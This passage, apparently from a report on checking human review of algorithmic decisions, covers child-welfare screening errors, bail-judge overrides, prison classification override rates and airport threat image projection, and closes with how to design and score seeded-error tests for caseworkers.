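| **Mandatory label, all cases** | 66% |
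| **Mandatory label, shown by mistake** | 57% |
| **Score of 11–15 that was too low** | Almost 60% |
| **Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high** | About 30% |

Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, so they were somewhat better than chance at spotting the mistaken ones, but they still investigated most of the families labeled in error. They did much better when the score was too low. Among calls that showed the same score, they investigated about twice as many of those whose true score was higher. Among calls that should have had a mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

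Scores that were too high made little difference to what staff did, except at the top of the scale. The hotline's staff may have looked harder for danger the scores understated than for danger they exaggerated, since overlooking a child at risk is worse than making an unnecessary visit. A single catch rate for the whole hotline would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of error.

The study also had a check that did not depend on the scores. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family should receive services. Of the calls with a displayed score of 11–15 that staff chose to investigate, more than half led to services when the true score was higher than the displayed one, compared with 15% of the others. The staff had evidently recognised families who needed help. The calls that staff closed cannot be checked this way because nobody visited those families.

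This accident worked like a seeded test because staff handled real calls without knowing which scores were wrong, and researchers could later compare their decisions with the correct scores. Ethics boards would probably not let a county plant false scores in live child-abuse cases, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a randomised trial would not have been ethically feasible.

A planned test would have given clearer evidence in some respects. The fault affected particular kinds of record, so the families with wrong scores were not a random sample. The "correct" score was also only what the model should have displayed, and overriding it was not necessarily a mistake. The county does not expect staff to follow every score, since a caller may report something that the records do not contain.

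Staff could also reach the right decision from the call and the records without noticing that the score was wrong. That would protect the child in that case but leave the fault in place to affect the next one. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. They add that such a display could also have discouraged staff from looking at the original records.

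Other offices may not get results this good. The Allegheny staff could open the same records the tool used, and they had learned to screen calls before it existed. Staff hired after it was introduced might have depended on it more. The tool also dates from 2016 and displayed only a number, while many current systems give fluent written reasons for their recommendations.

### Bail judges who override equally often

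The American bail judges discussed earlier show how little we can learn about an individual reviewer from an override rate. Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests).

Judges' overrides are hard to check because a defendant in jail cannot skip court. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether release would have gone well. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the results of the lenient judges' releases to help estimate what would have happened to people the strict judges detained. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same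 release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for releasing more people.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly seven in ten judges would have done better by choosing at random which cases to override.

The one in ten judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates did not show which judges to trust. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when setting bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent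 crime while on release.

The override rate can be more informative in other settings, such as hiring. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who more often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires. But the researchers needed data on how the hires turned out in order to establish this.

### Targets, paperwork and blame

An employer can set the override rate almost directly. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care for older Americans after they leave hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. According to STAT, managers told staff to keep stays within 3% of the estimate and later tightened the target to 1%, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. Employees working to such a target would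 rarely depart far from the algorithm, whatever they thought patients needed.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a planning guide for staff, families and care providers, and says that decisions follow Medicare's coverage criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients' families sued in Minnesota the same month. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the algorithm had replaced human judgment.

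The families' complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of more than 90%, because patients who appeal against a denial nearly always win. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals can't be applied to denials that nobody appealed. The two figures show that about two denials in every 1,000 were wrong, but not how many of the other 998 were.

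Paperwork affects the rate less directly. With the UK Home Office's IPIC tool, described earlier, officials reportedly have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, so an unsure official saves time by accepting it. The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject recommendations where appropriate.

The Allegheny figures are some evidence that extra steps need not stop people from overriding. Hotline staff had to persuade a supervisor to close a call with a mandatory label, and they still closed a third of those calls. But they had their own information about each case, and the county did not expect them to follow every score. An immigration official with less time or less evidence might give up more easily.

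Spanish officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked, according to a summary of the VioGén audit in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The auditors' sample was not representative, but one would expect this effect because officers need time to find evidence for a higher rating.

Fear of blame may also affect override rates. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail courts where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results are consistent with judges worrying less about a mistake when they can point to the algorithm. If so, a judge might follow a recommendation without being persuaded by it, and might have decided differently if the algorithm had recommended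 the opposite.

### The 5–15% band in American prisons

Unlike most fields, American prisons have an officially recommended range for the override rate. When a person enters prison, staff fill in a form that scores factors such as age, criminal record and past violence. The total gives a custody level, from minimum to maximum. Staff can override the level if they think it does not fit. According to federal guidance, they should do so for 5 to 15% of prisoners.

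The band goes back at least to *Objective Jail Classification Systems* (Austin, 1998), a guide for local jails written for the National Institute of Corrections, part of the US Justice Department. The guide recommends discretionary overrides in "approximately 5% to 15% of all cases classified" and cites no study for that range. A 2003 briefing from the institute applies the same range to prisons. By 2021, the second edition of the institute's prison guide, *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), called it "the general standard". Austin wrote or co-wrote all three documents, and none offers data to show that prisons inside the band classify people better than prisons outside it.

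The 2021 guide gives reasons for both limits. Too many overrides can make decisions inconsistent, which would defeat the purpose of a standard form. Staff who rarely override "may not be exercising their professional judgment", and some prisoners may end up at the wrong level as a result. The guide also lists a high override rate among the problems that have led prison systems to reassess their forms, so in effect it treats a high rate mainly as a sign that the form may be faulty.

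Either warning could be false. If the form were wrong for only 2% of prisoners and staff corrected every error, the override rate would be 2% and the prison would miss the standard. If the form were wrong for 40% and staff caught a quarter of the errors, the rate would be 10% and the prison would meet it. As with any override rate, the band can't be used to judge the form or the staff without separate evidence of how often the form is wrong.

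To get such evidence, Hardyman and Austin recommend having a second member of staff rescore the same prisoners. They consider a form reliable if the two scorers agree on each item in at least 80% of cases and on the custody level in at least 90%. Rescoring detects careless or inconsistent scoring, though two people can agree on a wrong level. They also recommend following prisoners over time to see whether those with higher scores break more rules. In his 1998 guide, Austin also recommends that jails track the reasons for overrides and how many each member of staff makes, which would reveal more than the overall rate does.

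The guidance adds that about half of discretionary overrides should move people to a higher level and half to a lower one. That makes sense only if the form errs equally in both directions. The 2021 guide warns that forms designed around male prisoners tend to put women at too high a level. In a women's prison that uses such a form, careful staff would mostly move people down, and an even split would suggest a problem.

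New Mexico's override rate depends heavily on which overrides are counted. Severson, Guerin and colleagues (2024), in *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study*, found overrides in about 45% of classification records, three times the upper limit of the federal band. But 93% of these overrides were mandatory. Department policy required them when, for instance, a person had been convicted of a certain kind of offence or needed mental health care, and they could only move people to a stricter level. The federal band covers discretionary overrides, which made up about 7% of the total, or roughly 3% of all records. By that measure, staff were overriding too rarely.

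*Snapshot analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's prison population* reports that prisoners who scored at Level II but went to Level III under a mandatory override broke prison rules about as often as those who scored at Level II and stayed there. It concludes that the department was supervising the overridden prisoners more strictly than necessary. But stricter custody may itself have reduced their misconduct, a problem that Severson and colleagues acknowledge in research of this kind. And if the department moved prisoners to give them mental health care, their good behaviour shows that the original score was a fair estimate of their risk, not that the move was a mistake.

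## How airports test screeners with projected threat images

Most of the override rates on record are weak evidence of how often reviewers catch errors, because nobody knew at the time which outputs were wrong. The fault in Allegheny County accidentally made it possible for researchers to identify the wrong outputs. Airports deliberately collect the same kind of evidence every day. Their X-ray software adds images of weapons and bombs to scans of bags and records whether screeners react.

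Screeners judge each bag themselves, whereas a benefits caseworker reviews a computer's recommendation. But nearly all bags are harmless, so screeners routinely let them through, much as caseworkers routinely approve recommendations. Stopping a bag that contains a weapon corresponds to overriding a wrong output.

### From the image library to the screener's record

Threat image projection (TIP) starts with a library of X-ray pictures of forbidden objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) describe a European airport that had two types of X-ray machine for cabin baggage, each with a library of about 1,000 pictures. The pictures showed some 250 objects from four angles each. At least 600 pictures in each library showed homemade bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. The airport replaced at least a tenth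 of the pictures every year, which makes it harder for screeners to memorize them.

As passengers' bags go through the machine, the software picks some at random and merges a picture from the library into each bag's X-ray image at a random position. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied did it to 2.9%. Its screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them but not which images it had altered, so the test was meant to be blind.

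A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message appears at once. If the threat was a projection, the screener must examine the image again without it, because the bag could still contain a real knife. If there was no projection, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), a screener who doesn't react to a projection within a set time gets a message saying they missed it. The software stores each hit or miss under the screener's login.

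A missed projection harms nobody, since the object exists only on the screen. An office that planted false benefit claims would have to make sure it never paid them. TIP also produces results quickly. It showed each screener at the European airport an average of 345 projections every six months, which at a projection rate of 2.9% means each screener looked at roughly 12,000 bags in that time.

Screeners who only ever see projected threats may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system indicates that it contains no projection. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason for airports to keep sending people through security with real forbidden items, which makes screeners more likely to expect a real threat.

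### Whole prepared bags and false alarms

Some TIP systems insert prepared images, each showing a whole bag with a weapon inside, between the images of real bags. Staff can inspect these images beforehand and remove any that look odd or are too easy. The method works only where screeners cannot see the real bags, since they might otherwise notice that the suitcase on the screen is not the one on the belt. It therefore suits hold baggage, which screeners can examine from another room. At the cabin-baggage checkpoints Buser and colleagues studied, the screener sat next to the machine.

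Another advantage of prepared images is that some can show harmless bags. If a screener stops a bag that the airport knows is harmless, that is a false alarm, the equivalent of overriding a correct output. Projecting weapons into real bags measures only the catch rate (which airport studies call the hit rate). A screener could catch every projection by pressing the button for every bag, although the long queue would soon make this obvious. A screener who pressed it for a few more doubtful bags each hour would also catch more projections, and would be much harder to spot.

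Counting how many real bags each screener rejects does not solve the problem, because not every rejection is a false alarm. The system at the European airport gave only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had correctly stopped many of them for reasons such as a bottle over 100 ml or a laptop left in its case.

### Why people miss rare threats

Airports also use TIP to counter the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, because real bombs and guns almost never appear. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues demonstrated the effect with volunteers who searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a version in which volunteers missed more of the same 20 threats when they appeared among 1,000 bags than among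 40. In another artificial baggage task, lowering the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016).

The frequency of threats affects professional screeners too. Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, with few threats in any set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

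A hospital study tested radiologists in much the same way that TIP tests screeners. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes how researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because people reading a special set of cases also know that they are being studied. Under either explanation, a test session full of errors can make reviewers look much better to an auditor than they are at work.

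Data from a mobile phone game about airport security suggest that how often each kind of object appears also affects whether people find it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see.

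Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when targets are rare. One explanation is that people give up the search sooner. Another is that they want more evidence before they report a target. In some experiments, people seem to have pressed "no" out of habit before they could stop themselves. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) argues that searchers' minds wander more often when targets are rare.

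The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection of rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. The finding that slower responses did not improve detection also matters outside airports, for example to an office that makes caseworkers wait before they can click "approve" in the hope that they will catch more errors.

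### A test that also changes how people search

Like the one approach that worked, TIP makes threats more common and tells screeners how they did. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who looked for a letter T among L shapes. A T appeared in one display in ten. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. Grouping the added displays together worked about as well as scattering them through the task, as TIP does.

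In a second experiment, students had to look for both T and O. When every extra display contained a T, the students became better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse happened when every extra display contained an O. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. The students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, so they were less likely to miss that letter by never looking at it. They did not examine more of the display before giving up.

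A fourth experiment removed the feedback from some students' extra displays. These students still got better at finding the letter that appeared often in those displays, which suggests that most of the benefit came from seeing more targets. Students got better at finding the less common letter only when they received feedback.

The benefit at an airport may be smaller than in the laboratory. In the first experiment, when the extra displays were scattered, every one contained a T, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. TIP raises the share of bags with a threat from almost nothing to a few per cent, and weapons vary much more than letters do. However, Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with airports that did not, and screeners said that TIP made the work more engaging.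 In medicine, by contrast, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. That leaves open whether one person working alone does better with inserted cases than without them.

An airport that wants both to test screeners and to improve their performance can run TIP all the time. This is a problem for an auditor who wants only to measure, because the score measures how well screeners do while a false threat appears in about every 34th bag, and they might do worse if the airport switched TIP off. An auditor who planted errors in a benefits office for a month could likewise find caseworkers more alert than they would be the rest of the year. If all the planted errors were of one kind, such as wrong dates of birth, the caseworkers might also learn to look for those and do no better with anything else.

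### How many projections make a fair score

A screener who catches 80 of 100 projections scores 80%, but that score depends partly on luck. Projections vary in difficulty, and another hundred might have produced a score of 74% or 86%. Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many projections a screener must see before the score reflects the screener's ability more than luck. They used 1,199,838 responses from 728 screeners, recorded over four years from July 2015.

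They measured this as reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

At a reliability of 0.8, 80% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences and 20% is chance. Nobody can observe true scores directly, so the researchers split each screener's results into two halves and checked whether people who did well in one half also did well in the other. To keep the halves comparable, they paired each screener's consecutive projections and randomly assigned one from each pair to each half. They repeated the split 10,000 times and averaged the correlations between the halves.

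Half of the results are less reliable than all of them, so this method needs a correction. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens when a test becomes k times as long:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of the longer one. Suppose 50 projections give a reliability of 0.5. Then 100 projections would give 0.67, 200 would give 0.8, and 450 would give 0.9.

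The formula's predictions closely matched what Buser and colleagues found when they varied the number of projections. This was not certain beforehand, because psychologists devised the formula for standardised tests, in which everyone answers the same questions, whereas every TIP image is different and a screener's ability may change over six months. The next table shows how many projections each screener needed and, in brackets, the share of screeners who saw fewer than that in six months.

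| Period | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First half-year** | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| **Eighth half-year** | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |
| **Average of all eight** | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Psychologists usually accept a reliability of 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for the person tested, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few projected images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough to reach 0.9.

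The numbers rose because the screeners' scores did. As the average catch rate approached and then passed 90%, the differences between screeners shrank, and chance made up a larger share of the differences that remained. This made screeners harder to rank, even though the margin of error on their scores fell over the four years.

A ranking and a catch rate are therefore different things to ask of a test. If an airport wants to know which screeners need help, it needs high reliability. If it wants to know whether its screeners as a group catch most of the projections, it can pool their results and get a precise answer even when it cannot tell one screener from another. For a single screener who catches 80% of projections, chance alone leaves a plausible range of roughly 71% to 87% after 100 projections and 75% to 84% after 345. (Other kinds of review may need different numbers, depending on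 how often reviewers miss errors and how much the planted errors vary.)

The researchers could not tell why scores rose. Screeners may have become better at finding weapons through training and experience, or they may have come to recognise pictures they had seen many times. The researchers suggest that an airport replace its easiest pictures when the average catch rate nears 90%.

An earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger was less favourable to TIP. It found reliability above 0.7 for hold baggage, where the system used whole prepared images, but no higher than 0.58 for cabin baggage. They suspected that the cabin projections were too easy and that the prepared images were of better quality. They also compared halves of the data without correcting for the shorter length of each half. The Spearman–Brown formula would raise 0.58 to 0.73, but this is approximate because the halves differed in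 size.

### Checking the scores against real weapons

A test can be reliable without being valid, which means measuring what it is supposed to measure. For example, some screeners might be consistently better than others at recognising projected pictures but no better at finding real bombs.

Airports can check this with covert tests, in which someone carries a real forbidden item through security. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' TIP scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests where the item was in a bag that went through the X-ray machine. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. For each test, the researchers used the screener's average TIP score from the six months before and after it, and allowed for the type of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of the test.

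Screeners with higher TIP scores were more likely to pass covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the TIP score multiplied the odds of passing, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, by 1.48 (the study's reported coefficient gives 1.46). If a typical screener passes 79% of covert tests, one whose TIP score is a standard deviation higher would pass about 85%, and one whose score is a standard deviation lower would pass about 72%. That is a real difference, but a high TIP score is far from a guarantee of passing. Some of the TIP results also came after the covert test, when staff had already discussed its outcome with the screener, so the scores were not purely a forecast.

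Previous evidence was mixed. While evaluating a mobile game for assessing screeners, Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in 2017, but no correlation in a second dataset. They concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear. The newer study is large, but it covers only one airport and one type of TIP.

The difficulty of the covert test had a larger effect than the screener's TIP score. The odds of passing the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds of passing the easiest. If screeners passed 90% of the easiest tests, they would pass only about half of the hardest. Hindsight may explain part of this effect, since the airport's quality control team rated the difficulty again after it knew the result and may have been inclined to call a missed item hard. Even so, the choice of test items can greatly affect the catch rate. *Individual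 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95%, against 21% in these covert tests. Comparing such figures requires knowing what the testers carried and how well they hid it.

In tests of similar difficulty, the odds of finding a knife were about half the odds of finding a gun, while screeners did about equally well with guns and bombs. Most images in the TIP libraries showed bombs and only a small share showed guns, so practice with projected images cannot fully explain these results.

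The average catch rate was higher for projections than for real items, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% on TIP would find 90% of real threats. TIP is more useful for comparing screeners and tracking changes in their performance. Covert tests are closer to the real task and can also cover manual searches and pat-downs, but they are too rare to judge individuals by. Over four years, the screeners in this comparison averaged about two and a half covert tests each and more than 1,000 TIP events.

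### Images that look fake

TIP is no longer a blind test if screeners can tell which threats are projected. The software doesn't account for how objects rest in a bag, so it may show a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or lying at an angle across a tray of neatly arranged items. Researchers call such flaws artifacts. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) first interviewed nine screeners about them. Several had noticed objects in impossible positions, but none had noticed any clue outside the image, such as a noise from the computer or a short delay.

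The researchers then asked 51 other screeners to rate 600 TIP images from a European airport. After correcting for the extra missed images they had included in the sample, they found that 24% of TIP images contained an artifact. In 17% the object was in an implausible place, and in 15% its angle looked wrong (some images had both flaws). When the researchers asked simply whether the threat looked artificial, the figure was 14%.

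Screeners also judged that 26% of the images showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In total, 34% of images had an artifact or an unrealistic scenario. These flaws were much more common when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than into a bag or suitcase (8%).

A flaw that screeners can see when asked to look for it may not help them find threats at work. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 screeners search the same 600 images, with and without the projected threats, among other harmless ones. Objects in impossible places were no easier to find, probably because a screener has to recognise the bomb before noticing that it passes through a shoe, and by then has already found it. Objects at odd angles were easier to find,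 perhaps because a screener notices the angle before recognising the object.

The effect on the overall score was small. An odd angle lowered the chance of missing a threat by about 6.5 percentage points, but only about one image in six had this flaw. The researchers estimate that without it, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to about 12.8%. This estimate comes from a statistical model of how image features affect one another, rather than from an experiment that added or removed the flaw. It also counts only artifacts that screeners consciously noticed.

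Easy hiding places distort the score more. When the researchers excluded images of uncluttered baggage, the detection rate fell by about 10 points. The airport's recorded rate was 88%, so screeners might catch nearer 78% of threats that someone had tried to hide. That is close to the 79% detection rate in the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, although the match could be a coincidence.

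Projecting more threats into cluttered bags would therefore make the test more realistic and produce fewer artifacts. The researchers advise against dropping the easy images altogether, because screeners might then stop paying attention to trays of loose items. A benefits office that planted only subtle errors could have the same problem if its caseworkers learned to skip the obvious ones.

### What happens to screeners with low scores

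Many countries require airports to use TIP. In the EU, a 2015 aviation security regulation sets the rules. A 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues reports that, under this regulation, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum TIP score must take extra training and pass an image-interpretation test before returning to work. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must also take remedial training, according to Becker and colleagues, who cite the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

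Screeners may face these consequences because of bad luck as well as carelessness. Suppose the minimum score were 75% and a screener's true catch rate were 80%. With 100 projections, that screener would fall below the minimum by chance about 9% of the time, and with 345, about 1% of the time. Screeners at the European airport saw an average of 58 projections a month, so if the airport had scored them monthly, this screener would have failed about one month in six. An airport can reduce such mistakes by scoring over a longer period or projecting more threats.

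Penalties also make the missing false-alarm rate more important. A screener whose score is close to the minimum has a reason to press the button whenever in doubt, because with images projected into real bags, doing so could only raise the score. Extra searches delay passengers but may still be justified if they stop a bomb. In a benefits office, the same incentive could harm claimants, as could a minimum override rate.

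Outsiders seldom see the results. The United States treats TIP performance data as sensitive security information, which Becker and colleagues say makes it hard to find out how much airports have tried to improve the system by adjusting the images, their frequency or the feedback. Airports have good reason not to reveal which weapons their screeners miss. But Buser and colleagues published four years of catch rates without naming the airport, so keeping the details secret need not prevent outside researchers from checking whether screeners are looking.

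## How to design and score a seeded-error test

An office that reviews loan, benefit or hiring decisions can test its reviewers much as airports test baggage screeners, but the test takes more work to prepare. An airport can add a picture of a gun to the X-ray image of almost any bag, while the office needs a believable case file for each wrong decision it plants.

Planting errors is worthwhile mainly because real ones are scarce. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, experts would have to decide roughly 3,000 claims from scratch to find 30 errors. The office can instead plant 30 wrong recommendations and test its caseworkers on those. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) notes that American clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

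### Building the wrong cases

The office's own past failures are the best source of seeded errors. They turn up in successful appeals, complaints and decisions that staff later corrected. A lender whose software once counted a single bonus as regular monthly income could seed that same error. Hiring tools often give candidates a "fit" score using weights the recruiter sets, as the ICO describes, so a tester could seed a score calculated with the weights for a different job.

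Such records leave out errors that nobody noticed, which are probably harder to spot. If experts have re-decided a random sample of recommendations to estimate the system's error rate, the mistakes they found belong in the test too.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and introducing one known change, steps that would also suit an office. Suppose two experienced caseworkers separately decide a closed claim and agree that the family should get £400 a month. The tester saves that version and makes a copy in which the software has counted a child twice and recommends £480. The birth certificates stay in the file, so a reviewer who checks them can find the mistake. If the two caseworkers had disagreed, the claim couldn't be used as a seed, because nobody could say whether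 an override was right.

The tester also needs to know how hard each seeded error is to find. One way is to give the files to a few experienced colleagues, tell them that each file may contain an error, and allow them plenty of time to look. If they all find the error, it is easy. If only half of them do, it is hard, and if none do, the file may lack the evidence needed to find it.

The mix of easy and hard seeds can change a score a lot. Suppose a caseworker catches 95% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones. That caseworker would score about 77% on a test with 20 easy seeds and 10 hard ones, but about 58% on a test with 10 easy seeds and 20 hard ones. It is therefore better to report the results separately, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends doing so by type of error, with a margin of error for each. An office that wants a single figure can weight each catch rate by how common that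 type of error is among its real failures.

Some test cases should be controls, in which the recommendation is correct, to measure the false-override rate. Suppose a caseworker overrides 27 of 30 seeds but also 6 of 30 controls. If that 20% false-override rate held for 9,500 correct recommendations, the caseworker would overturn 1,900 of them. Controls also help to disguise the seeds. If the tester makes every test case by reworking an old file, and every reworked file contains an error, caseworkers can pass the test by learning to recognise reworked files.

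### Placing the seeds and stopping them

The office's software should choose at random when each test case appears and who gets it. Caseworkers who receive different test cases in a different order can't easily warn one another, and nobody can save the easy ones for a favoured colleague.

A seeded case also has to look real in every system the caseworker can open. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, adds made-up cases to the work of several sections, including drugs, firearms and fingerprints. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the laboratory first studied how evidence normally reached each section, so that the made-up cases would arrive the same way. A benefits office would have to give each seeded claim a plausible reference number, arrival date and payment history.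 A claimant who appears in one database but not in the others would reveal the test.

The computer system that issues decisions must hold every seeded file, whatever the caseworker does with it. A hidden marker on the file can trigger the hold, and the tester can check each day that every seeded file sent out has come back. Even with the decision held, a careful caseworker may phone the claimant, write to an employer or report suspected fraud, so the contact details in the file should lead to the tester.

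Programmers sometimes plant faults in software to see whether testers find them. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, quotes a standard engineering guide on "the obvious risk of leaving them there". In Cameron's worked example, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults, so 27 planted faults remain in the program. An office that uses overrides to improve its software should likewise remove the seeded errors from that data, or it will correct mistakes the software never made.

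Before the test begins, the tester should decide what counts as a catch. A caseworker might override the £480 recommendation because of the child, because of an imagined problem with the rent, or without giving a reason. All three stop the wrong payment, but only the first shows that the caseworker found the error. Recording both the override and the reason lets the tester count all overrides and also count those that identified the error. The tester also needs a rule for caseworkers who ask for more evidence instead of approving or overriding.

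Afterwards, the caseworker should see the file again with the error pointed out. Caseworkers probably learn most from immediate feedback, but it also reveals the seed, and they can then describe it to colleagues. An office could delay feedback until everyone due to receive that seed has reviewed it, or use each seed only once.

### How many seeds are enough

If a caseworker catches every seed, that is encouraging but could be luck. Someone who misses 10% of errors has a 90% chance of catching each seed, so their chance of catching 29 in a row is just under 5% (0.9²⁹). If a caseworker catches 29 out of 29, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%.

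For any number of seeds n, the highest plausible miss rate m after a perfect score is the solution of:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small miss rates the answer is close to:

m ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications among their patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not one of 2%. The paper gives the rule for n above 30. For smaller n, the rule slightly overstates the limit.

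Some statistical software gives a higher figure. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its program Prism leaves a 2.5% chance, not 5%, that the true rate is above the limit. To show a miss rate below 10% by that stricter standard, a caseworker would need to catch 36 seeded errors in a row.

The next table shows how many seeds it takes to support each of three claims, and how many cases a caseworker would have to review to encounter that many if 2% of cases were seeds.

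| Claim, with 95% confidence | Seeds needed with no misses | Cases reviewed at a 2% seeding rate | Seeds needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miss rate below 10%** | 29 | 1,450 | 46 |
| **Miss rate below 5%** | 59 | 2,950 | 93 |
| **Miss rate below 1%** | 299 | 14,950 | 473 |

A caseworker who reviews 40 claims a day would need about seven weeks to get through 1,450. The office could finish sooner by seeding 10% of cases, but people find more errors when errors are common, so the result would be a less accurate measure of ordinary work.

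Most caseworkers will miss some seeds, and each caseworker's score is only a rough estimate of their true catch rate. A caseworker who catches 24 of 30 seeds scores 80%, but their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. If ten caseworkers catch 240 of 300 seeds between them, the plausible range for the group narrows to about 75% to 84%.

The same arithmetic applies to controls. A caseworker who overrides none of 100 controls could still have a false-override rate of up to 3%, or as many as 285 needless overrides in 9,500 correct recommendations. Checking the overrides caseworkers make on real claims is an easier way to estimate a rate that low.

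### Estimating how many real errors got through

A seeded test can also produce an estimate of how many real errors the caseworkers missed. The method comes from software testing, and QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I* traces it to a proposal that Harlan Mills of IBM made in 1972. Testers search a program that contains both planted faults and an unknown number of real ones. If they find 60% of the planted faults, they have probably found about 60% of the real ones too. This gives the formula:

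real errors ≈ real errors found × seeds planted ÷ seeds found

Suppose caseworkers find 24 of 40 seeded errors in a month and correctly override 30 real ones. The estimated total of real errors is then 30 × 40 ÷ 24, or 50, which implies that the caseworkers missed 20. Someone has to check that the 30 overrides were justified, because counting mistaken ones would inflate the estimate.

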